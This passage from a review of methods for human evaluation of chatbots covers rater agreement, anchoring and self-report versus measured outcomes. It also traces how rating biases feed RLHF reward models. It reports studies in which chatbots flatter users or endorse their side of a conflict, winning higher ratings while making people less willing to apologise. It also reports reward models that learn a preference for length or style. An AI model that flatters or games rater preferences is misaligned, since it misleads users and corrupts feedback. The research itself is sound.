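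Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference still had the highest agreement, but it separated readability from coherence less clearly than the Likert scale did. The two qualities are different, since a fluent reply can be off the subject. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.1 under the Likert scale, but 0.79 with a fixed reference. Raters may have agreed so well partly because they stayed close to the reference value and stopped distinguishing between the two questions.

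Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested 77 raters for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. Half of the raters saw a reference reply written by a person and labelled 100, while the others saw no reference. Some raters judged readability and coherence on one screen, and others on separate screens.

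| Questions | Average rating without the reference | Average rating with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| On separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |

The reference moved ratings closer to 100. It also raised agreement in three of four cases, most for coherence rated on a separate screen, where the coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.73. For readability rated on a separate screen, agreement fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84.

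A reference can legitimately help raters by giving them a common idea of what a good reply looks like. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the number and the human reply together, so they couldn't tell which one had the effect. If an anchor raises every system's score equally, it doesn't change the comparison between them, but it does matter when a team reports that its chatbot scored 73 out of 100 or compares that score with one from a study that used a different reference.

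### Filtering raters with a deliberately bad chatbot

Some studies ask raters to use a 0-to-100 scale without a reference and deal with unreliable raters afterwards. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) developed this approach for chatbots. Raters show how far they agree with a statement by choosing a point on a line labelled only at its ends. A 2024 competition used the method to compare seven chatbots (Graham, Qureshi and colleagues, *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat*, 2024).

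Three of the chatbots were competition entries and four were baselines. In each session, a rater discussed a podcast topic with all seven in random order, and also with an eighth chatbot that the organisers knew to be bad. Raters judged every conversation on eight qualities. The organisers ran a significance test on each person's ratings and kept only people who had rated the bad chatbot significantly below the others. Of the 476 raters, 84 (17.64%) passed.

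This strict filter still lets some careless raters through. If raters who answered at random passed 5% of the time and attentive ones always passed, about 21 of the 84 would have answered at random. The filter may also exclude honest raters who didn't find the bad chatbot much worse. The bad chatbot wasn't one of the seven competitors, so filtering doesn't directly favour any of them, but the ranking reflects the views of raters who agree with the organisers about what is bad.

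Next, the organisers converted each person's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This corrects for leniency and for raters who use only a small part of the scale. The organisers then compared each pair of chatbots with a Mann–Whitney test. One baseline beat all the others and one entry lost to all the others, so they treated the five in between as tied for second.

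Each chatbot had 1,088 ratings, but these came from only 136 conversations, each rated on eight questions. If the test counted each rating separately, it overstated the amount of evidence. The test also compares separate groups, so it doesn't use the fact that every rater talked to every chatbot. A paired analysis of one overall score per conversation would avoid both problems.

### Developers, students and crowd workers

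Even attentive raters may judge differently because of who they are. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) reused their 400 conversations to compare four groups of raters: the 46 students who had held the conversations, 8 students who only read them, 32 professional crowd workers and 3 chatbot developers who hadn't worked on any of the four systems.

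The groups often disagreed about individual conversations, with Krippendorff's alpha rarely above 0.5. To see whether they still ranked the chatbots alike, the researchers calculated the effect size between each pair of chatbots for every group and compared these effect sizes across groups. For 1-to-5 ratings, the average difference was rarely above 0.2 unless one group was the developers. Effect sizes from side-by-side choices differed more between groups, so the researchers recommend ratings.

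A difference of 0.2 is close to what chance would produce. If two groups had identical opinions and each rated 100 conversations per chatbot, their effect sizes would still differ by about 0.16 on average. There is therefore little reason to think that students and crowd workers rank chatbots differently on a 1-to-5 scale, though small differences are possible.

The developers' ratings often differed from other groups' by more than 0.4. They rated the chatbots further apart, particularly on grammar, where their average effect size was 1.10, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. Professional experience may make people more sensitive to grammatical faults. But there were only three developers, all from one university project, so the result could reflect their personal standards. The researchers advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users will think. This advice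 is relevant to the 13% of papers in which authors rate their own systems.

When the groups judged whether chatbots contradicted themselves and whether they gave specific information, the crowd workers and the students who only read the transcripts agreed most closely. Someone outside a conversation may be better placed to check such points, but it is harder for them to judge how much the user enjoyed it.

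Müller and colleagues had outsiders score film conversations on 18 qualities while imagining themselves as the person who wanted a recommendation. An agreement coefficient that doesn't adjust for how strict each rater is was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, but raters agreed to some extent once the researchers adjusted for strictness. Because of the halo effect, the researchers recommend a short questionnaire for rating transcripts instead of all 18 items.

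The study measures how far outsiders agree with one another, but it doesn't compare their scores with the speakers' own, so it can't show whether outsiders are right about the user's experience. Liu and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale. Experts reviewed 60 of their chatbot conversations and agreed moderately with the people who had taken part, at 0.44 to 0.51.

### Raters and current chatbots

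Studies of newer models also find that people agree much more on facts than on preferences. In *PresenceBench* (2026), two raters compared 600 pairs of language model responses, with both raters judging about a fifth of the pairs. Their agreement coefficient was 0.96 on whether responses were correct but only 0.55 on which response was better. The coefficient can be high when nearly all responses are correct, so the gap may partly reflect how often the models were correct.

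Agreement was lower still in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where outside raters read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying. Two raters gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. They called 22% of the pairs "about the same", and when neither rater did so, agreement rose to 65%. The researchers had told raters to ignore whether the chatbot completed the task, which would have been the easiest thing to agree on.

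*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) comes closer to the design of the older experiments than these studies, which don't compare rating methods. It evaluated three language models for healthcare chatbots both by scoring each answer separately for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and by comparing the models' answers in pairs. The separate scores had only three options ("yes", "somewhat" and "no"), so two good answers will often get the same score, and a direct comparison may be the only way to tell which is better.

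Older findings about raters' behaviour are the most likely to hold for current chatbots, because better chatbots don't change how people rate. People will still differ in strictness, stay close to a number they have just seen, favour the first option and remember the end of a conversation best, so random ordering and a crossed design remain useful.

The ranking of methods is less likely to carry over, because it depended on how the chatbots differed. Choosing the better reply at each turn worked best when one chatbot often wrote nonsense, a fault that is now rare. Two current chatbots are more likely to differ in length, tone or accuracy. Showing replies side by side makes differences in length easy to notice, and neither method reveals a confident error the rater doesn't recognize. A team that doesn't know which kind of difference to expect can have the same raters use both methods on a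 small sample, with some time in between, and check whether both favour the same chatbot.

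## Checking self-reports against measured outcomes

Raters can agree with each other and still favour the less accurate chatbot. Suppose five raters compare chatbots C and D on ten medical questions. C's answers all sound certain, and six are wrong. D's answers mention doubts, and one is wrong. Every rater gives all of C's answers a 5 and all of D's a 3. Krippendorff's alpha is 1, and another panel with the same tastes would give the same ratings. Anyone who took this agreement as evidence of accuracy would choose C, the less accurate chatbot.

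These ratings are reliable but not valid. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other raters or on another day. Validity is how well it measures what the conclusion is about. Because validity depends on the conclusion, the same 5s and 3s may be good evidence for a different one, such as that people like C's manner.

Reliability does limit validity. If rating errors are unrelated to the outcome, then

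$$|\text{correlation of rating and outcome}| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability of the rating}}$$

In the film conversations described earlier, a single satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, so its correlation with an outcome could be at most 0.55. Averaging five ratings raises this limit to 0.83. However, high reliability does not guarantee that ratings correlate with the outcome, as the panel that prefers C shows.

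Real raters could mistake fluency for correctness. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to process. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Yet 9 of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used Likert ratings to judge whether answers were correct and complete. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one.

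### What users cannot see in a supportive reply

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who describe their troubles on Reddit, either to vent or to ask for advice, and looked for a difference that users' ratings might not show. They posted the paper in May as *When Support Escalates Distress* and revised it in September as *What Users Cannot See*.

In the first study, a language model answered posts in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. The May version used 3,000 posts and 9,000 replies by GPT-5.3. In the revised version, two other language models scored replies on soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame). The table gives these scores in standard deviations from the default style, next to ratings from ordinary readers in the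 third study.

| Style | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing | Helpfulness (0–4) | Desirability (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

In the second study, two raters from a university's professional counselling programme judged 60 replies, without knowing each reply's style, as a check on the automated scores. Their agreement with each other was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The language models' agreement with the raters' average was between 0.63 and 0.72.

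In the third study, 94 adults in the United States each read one post and its three replies in random order. They rated the friend style 0.10 points higher on helpfulness than the therapist style, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. This interval lies well within the half-point limit that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that readers found the two styles about equally helpful. A team that collected only these ratings would not have learned that one style endorsed users' accounts more than the other.

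The readers also tried to identify the three behaviours. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both counselling raters had marked, compared with 86% for soothing. Chi and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers have particular difficulty with endorsement, but the readers may just have been less willing to report it. They wrongly reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where both counselling raters had marked it absent, compared with 41% for soothing. A standard measure that allows for such differences, d′, is about 1.3 for all three behaviours. However, individual readers agreed much less about endorsement than about the other two behaviours, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08 compared with 0.27 and 0.29.

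Nobody in these studies was seeking help, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse. Endorsement may be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. The studies are evidence that helpfulness ratings can miss a difference in what a chatbot does, but they don't establish whether that difference harms users.

### Flattery and users' judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured effects on users. In their live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified.

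People rated the flattering version 0.46 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale and 0.61 points higher for how likely they were to use it again. Afterwards, they were also 1.03 points more certain that they had been in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Another 1,605 people took part in two experiments with imaginary conflicts. Participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, read a flattering or critical reply, and wrote a letter to the other party. Flattery again raised the quality ratings and people's belief that they were right. About half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

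The letters are the strongest evidence of a change in behaviour, because the other outcomes are answers on a scale. But the letters were addressed to imaginary people, and the researchers describe their analysis of the letters as exploratory. In the live experiment, some users may have been in the right, so wanting less to apologise was not always a worse outcome.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the quality gap could arise because people like flattery, dislike condemnation, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to design. Whatever the reason for the gap, a team that chose between these two versions by quality ratings would pick the one that made people surer of themselves in conflicts where others thought they were wrong. Developers face the same problem when they use ratings to train a chatbot.

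### Medical advice

Accuracy is easier to check in medicine. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with an older language model. Four physicians sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. About 100 people then rated a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. The raters judged the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. The physicians checked only the model's answers, so the comparison assumes that the doctors' answers were better.

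A correct answer may still fail to help the person who reads it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, therefore measured people's decisions. Each of 600 people in Germany read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% among those who saw ChatGPT's.

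Participants in this trial saw a page of advice instead of chatting, and they took part in March 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots. Kopka and colleagues didn't collect satisfaction ratings in the trial, but in 24 separate interviews, people trusted advice more when it seemed personal or the exchange felt social. Neither quality makes advice correct, so a system could gain trust without improving anyone's decisions.

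Two recent studies collected ratings alongside an independent check, and the two kinds of evidence mostly agreed. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tools that judge how urgently a patient needs care. One was a language model with a prompt, and the other also followed a set of rules. Two clinicians and two laypeople rated both tools' output for 40 cases, and both pairs preferred the tool without the rules. In a separate test on 10,030 emergency cases, that tool also chose the correct one of five urgency levels more often, 57.5% of the time compared with 42.8% for the other.

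With only two tools, ratings and accuracy would rank them in the same order half the time by chance. The ratings were valid evidence of which tool was better, but poor evidence that patients could safely rely on it. The clinicians gave the better tool 5.94 out of 6 for user trust, but in the larger test it underestimated the urgency of 67% of the patients in the most urgent category, nearly always by one level.

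The other study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a medical appointment. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions that followed a structured process. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared, confident and satisfied. Clinicians who independently reviewed the conversations found the structured versions more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, but rated all three versions similarly safe. The users' higher satisfaction matched a real difference in content, although neither measure covers what happened at the appointment.

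### Feeling faster and being faster

The widest gap between self-report and outcome comes from a trial of AI coding tools by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each of 246 tasks, with equal probability.

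| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After many hours of using AI, the developers still thought it had saved them time. In the measured results, they were slower with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% slower).

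Sixteen people is fewer than in the A/B study, but each completed about 15 tasks. The researchers randomized tasks within each person, so a fast developer contributed to both conditions. They also adjusted for how long the developer had expected each task to take without AI, which removed some of the variation in difficulty. For tasks done without AI, these forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times.

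A rough calculation shows how much the number of tasks mattered. Working backwards from the confidence interval, the standard error was about 0.079 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used. With 136 tasks in one condition and 110 in the other, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 for a single task. If each developer had done only one task, with eight people in each condition, the standard error would have been

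$$0.62 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{8}} = 0.31$$

The same 19% slowdown would then have had a confidence interval from almost 40% faster to about 130% slower.

Many tasks per developer would not make up for having few developers if the effect of AI varied greatly between them, as raters' preferences did in the emoji study. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they allowed for correlation between tasks from the same developer, and somewhat wider ones when they resampled developers as well as tasks. The trial therefore supports a conclusion about developers like these, working on large projects they know well with the tools of early 2025. More tasks would have made the measured result more precise but would not have corrected the developers' belief that they were faster.

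The measured times were also self-reports, since developers recorded how long each task took. Becker and colleagues checked these times against screen recordings and found a 25% slowdown from the recordings and 24% from the reported times on the same tasks. So the developers could accurately report how long a task had taken, but they made mistakes when comparing that time with how long the work would have taken without AI, which none of them had observed.

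The 19% figure no longer describes current tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so measured times can also give invalid results when participants choose which tasks are timed.

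Self-reported gains have become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

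### Where self-report is the right measure

Users' own reports are the best available evidence of whether they enjoyed a conversation, trusted a chatbot or felt understood. A counsellor reading a transcript can recognise that a reply endorses the user's account, but can't tell whether the user felt understood. Transcript readers also often disagree with the people who had the conversation, as the comparison of live and offline ratings showed.

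The same answers become weak evidence when researchers use them to answer a different question. Cheng and colleagues' participants could say whether they trusted the flattering chatbot, but their trust doesn't show that the chatbot was trustworthy. In METR's trial, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using the coding tool afterwards. Asking developers about effort might have given a valid answer, even though asking them about speed did not.

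Self-reports improve when several questions cover the same feeling. Cheng and colleagues used an established trust scale, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list its questions in a preprint of the same title. Six questions cover moral trust, including whether the chatbot is truthful and has integrity, and four cover trust in its performance, including whether it is dependable. Researchers can score the two separately to see whether people think a chatbot is well-meaning but incompetent.

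Researchers often check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently one person answers related questions. For *k* questions with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Three questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, and six give 0.86. Alpha only measures reliability, so if flattery raises the answers to all six questions, alpha will be high and the scale will consistently measure the effect of flattery. Validating the scale also requires other evidence of trust, such as whether people follow the chatbot's advice.

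### Blinding and comparison

Telling people that a reply came from a person can raise its ratings, apparently without changing how much it influences them. In one of their experiments with imaginary conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some people that an AI-written reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from a person rated it 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust. The label had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

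Even the medical experts in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source. A team should therefore hide the systems' names from raters and, as Elangovan and colleagues advise, shuffle which system appears as "A" and which as "B". Raters may still recognise a system by its style. Chi and colleagues asked their readers to guess each reply's style, and the readers were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Asking for this guess adds only one question and shows how well the blinding worked. Blinding can't remove the effect of flattery or confident wording, because these are part of the reply.

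A comparison condition helps account for influences that affect the ratings of every system. If people give a chatbot 4.2 out of 5, some of that score may come from the pleasure of talking about themselves. Comparing their ratings with those of a second group that talks to another chatbot for the same length of time largely cancels out this effect. The choice of comparison determines what the difference means. The visit-preparation study used a basic chatbot, so its results show the benefit of the structured process over ordinary chat, but not whether either chatbot is better than a printed checklist.

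### Novelty and the wish to please

People may also rate a chatbot highly because it is new to them. Elangovan and colleagues cite usability research in which a product's appearance strongly influenced people's opinions at first or in a single test, but much less after longer use. A polished style could have the same temporary effect on chatbot ratings. The experiments on flattery and emotional support can't rule this out, because each participant had only one conversation or read only a few replies.

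If both chatbots are equally unfamiliar, novelty should affect them about equally. Novelty is a bigger problem when existing users compare a new version with the one they use every day. The team can then let people use both for several weeks and see whether the gap shrinks. Becker and colleagues similarly checked for learning by leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI, and the slowdown stayed about the same.

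Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may try to give answers that support it. A student who tests a classmate's chatbot, for example, has a reason to rate it generously. Blinding removes some of this pressure if raters can't tell which system is the team's, and so does having someone outside the team collect the ratings. Kopka and colleagues did not tell participants that another group was seeing advice from a different system, and they paid a small bonus for a correct final decision.

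Knowing earlier results can also change how people answer. In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they remembered the gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial. Remembering it may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

Participants' wish to please can change what they do, so it can affect measured outcomes as well as ratings. Some developers in the first METR trial said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among these developers and those who had used AI normally.

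## What happens when ratings train a reward model

Developers also use people's judgements to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An error in the ratings can then affect the chatbot's behaviour as well as what a paper reports about it.

### From pairs of responses to a score

A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers can also turn single ratings into pairs, as Bansal and colleagues did when they counted the higher of two scores as a preference. They then train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce one number, to give each response a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

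$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores show which response people would prefer but not whether either is good enough.

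Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss over all the pairs. The loss for one pair is

$$-\ln P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. When 70% of raters prefer A, the average loss is smallest if A scores 0.85 points higher, because the formula then gives a 70% probability that a rater chooses A. The reward model therefore learns how often people choose a response, whatever their reasons. It scores responses that nobody has rated by learning which features tend to go with being chosen.

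In the last step, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength λ keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal result of this optimization:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

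Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives response *y*. Small differences in score can cause large changes in behaviour. For example, if A scores 0.2 points more than B and λ is 0.1, the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4.

### Independent mistakes and shared preferences

Suppose careful readers would prefer a concise answer to a longer one 55% of the time. In one dataset, 20% of the labels come from inattentive raters who choose at random. In another, 20% come from raters who choose the longer answer without weighing the content. The last column of the table assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training and that λ is 0.1.

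| Labels | Share preferring the concise answer | Concise answer's lead in score | Chatbot gives the concise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 20% coin flips | 54% | +0.16 | 83% |
| 20% always choose the longer answer | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |

Both datasets contain the same number of careless labels. The coin flips reduce the concise answer's lead, but the preference for length reverses it, leaving the concise answer with 44% of the labels. After optimization, the concise answer makes up 8% of the chatbot's answers.

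More labels reduce the chance variation in these shares. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so either dataset could put either answer ahead. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point, which lets the developer with the coin flips be confident in the right order but makes the other developer equally confident in the wrong order. Independent mistakes only partly average out. Even with unlimited labels, the first dataset gives 54% instead of 55%.

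Raters in the emoji audit preferred longer responses, though the strength of the preference varied. Tests suggest that reward models learn such preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses that may differ in style as well as content. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an earlier Skywork model, chose correctly 88.9% of the time when style favoured the better response, but only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, when style favoured the worse one. Earlier Skywork models learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, so the bias may not have come only from people.

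### How accurate a reward model can look

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the same response as a rater. The rater's own mistakes limit this figure, as they do for an LLM judge. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response with probability *a*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 70% of the time,

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{0.4}}{2}\approx 0.82$$

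A perfect reward model would match a single rater only 82% of the time, because the rater is wrong the other 18%. A model that picks the better response 90% of the time would match the rater about 75% of the time.

The limit can also be lower. If raters were unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 70% of the time, but no model could match more than 70% of individual raters' labels. If raters share a bias, their errors are not independent, and a reward model that has learned the bias can match more labels than one that always picks the better response.

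The best reward model by Liu, Zeng and colleagues matched 79.8% of the labels in PPE Preference, a benchmark of 16,000 human choices from the website Chatbot Arena. Some of the mismatches may be due to rater error.

Small differences between reward models are also hard to detect. Suppose a team tests one model on one set of comparisons and another model on a second set, and their true accuracies are 75% and 77%. For 80% power, each set needs

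$$n=\frac{2.80^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.77\times0.23)}{0.02^2}\approx 7{,}100$$

Testing both models on the same pairs usually takes far fewer pairs than testing each on separate pairs. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them. If the better model alone is right on 6% of the pairs and the other alone is right on 4%, about 2,000 pairs are enough. This reduction depends on the models making many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the team would still need about 7,100 pairs, but it could test both models on each one.

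### Whether labels record stable preferences

The calculations so far assume that each rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often do not. They draw on survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. Their main concern is judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

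They tested the idea on two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by looking for cases where one person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The threshold affects how surprising these rates are. It is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, so about a third of the shifts would be at least that large if they followed a normal distribution. The stronger evidence in PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, where 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

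Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severity could cause the apparent consistency. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Both datasets contain scores for single items, while reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, which may be easier to make consistently. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

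Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's state at the time of rating can also bias the ratings. People who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measurements of raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little is publicly known about the working conditions of people who compare chatbot responses.

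In the paper's example, 20% of the labels come from raters in an altered state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting response. This raises the overall share of labels favoring that response by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. That shift alone would lead the reward model to score the comforting response 0.12 higher than an equally good one.

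Raters who work under the same conditions may also give similar answers. This lowers the effective sample size, as repeated ratings from one person do, but it doesn't change the 3-point shift. All these numbers are illustrative.

The proposed audit would check whether raters' preferences drift over a work session or change after a run of distressing prompts. The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure. Only the companies have the records of individual raters' work needed to test this.

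### What careful labelling adds

In the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how much the labelling procedure matters. Fewer than 20 raters, including some of the paper's authors, spent about nine months checking preference pairs. They could use search engines and language models to verify facts and code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers treated the results as gold labels, then relabelled the same pairs in four other ways and measured how well the new labels agreed with the gold ones.

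| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

If the gold labels were correct and unaided raters made independent mistakes, two such raters would agree on 69% of the objective pairs, close to the 70% in the earlier example. Adding language models to human work raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs, where tools can help a rater check facts, but by only 1 point on subjective pairs, where the choice is a matter of taste.

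Agreement with gold labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The original raters used language models themselves, so methods that resemble theirs have an advantage. They also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better, which probably raised all the figures. Under the procedure, raters received instructions on which qualities to look for in each pair, and the researchers acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

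The project also tested whether a larger dataset could make up for poor labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

In a smaller experiment, labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from raters who followed the full procedure raised it by 3.2. The sets of labels covered different pairs of responses, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be.

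### An early chatbot trained on its users' reactions

Jaques, Shen and colleagues trained chatbots on human feedback in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and had a small panel judge the results. They collected about 45,000 exchanges between users and more than 40 chatbots. Users could vote replies up or down but rarely did, so the researchers rewarded signs of enjoyment in what users wrote, such as laughter or positive sentiment, and some features of the chatbot's own replies, such as asking questions. They calculated these rewards directly from the text instead of training a reward model on choices between responses.

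Eighty crowd workers gave 600 ratings in total, each after at least six turns with the chatbot. Each chatbot received 40 ratings on five 7-point scales: quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows the sum of the five scores, which can range from 5 to 35, and how positively users reacted during the chats, in standard deviations from the average.

| Chatbot | Total rating, with 95% confidence interval | Positive reactions |
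|---|---|---|
| Not trained on feedback | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Trained with a penalty for drifting, first version | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| Trained with a penalty for drifting, second version | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Trained with a rival method | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
| Trained without the penalty | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |

The versions with the penalty were significantly better than the other trained chatbots in an analysis of variance (*p* < 0.005), which supports the researchers' main claim that the penalty improves this kind of training. Without the penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions asked them constantly, in long sentences that made little sense.

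The chatbot version that wasn't trained on feedback scored 3.85 points higher than the best trained version, which gives a *t* of about 3, so the study doesn't show that this training improved the chatbot. The trained versions drew more positive reactions, as intended, but people rated them lower, largely because they repeated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that their rewards don't fully capture what makes a conversation good.

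They also compared chatbots trained on a single reward each and concluded that implicit signals worked better than users' votes. The panel was too small to support that conclusion. The chatbot trained on votes scored 14.53, and the best of the others, trained to avoid repetition, scored 15.48. The difference of 0.95 has a standard error of about 1.4. With 40 ratings per chatbot, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points. All these calculations treat the ratings as independent, although each person gave seven or eight on average.

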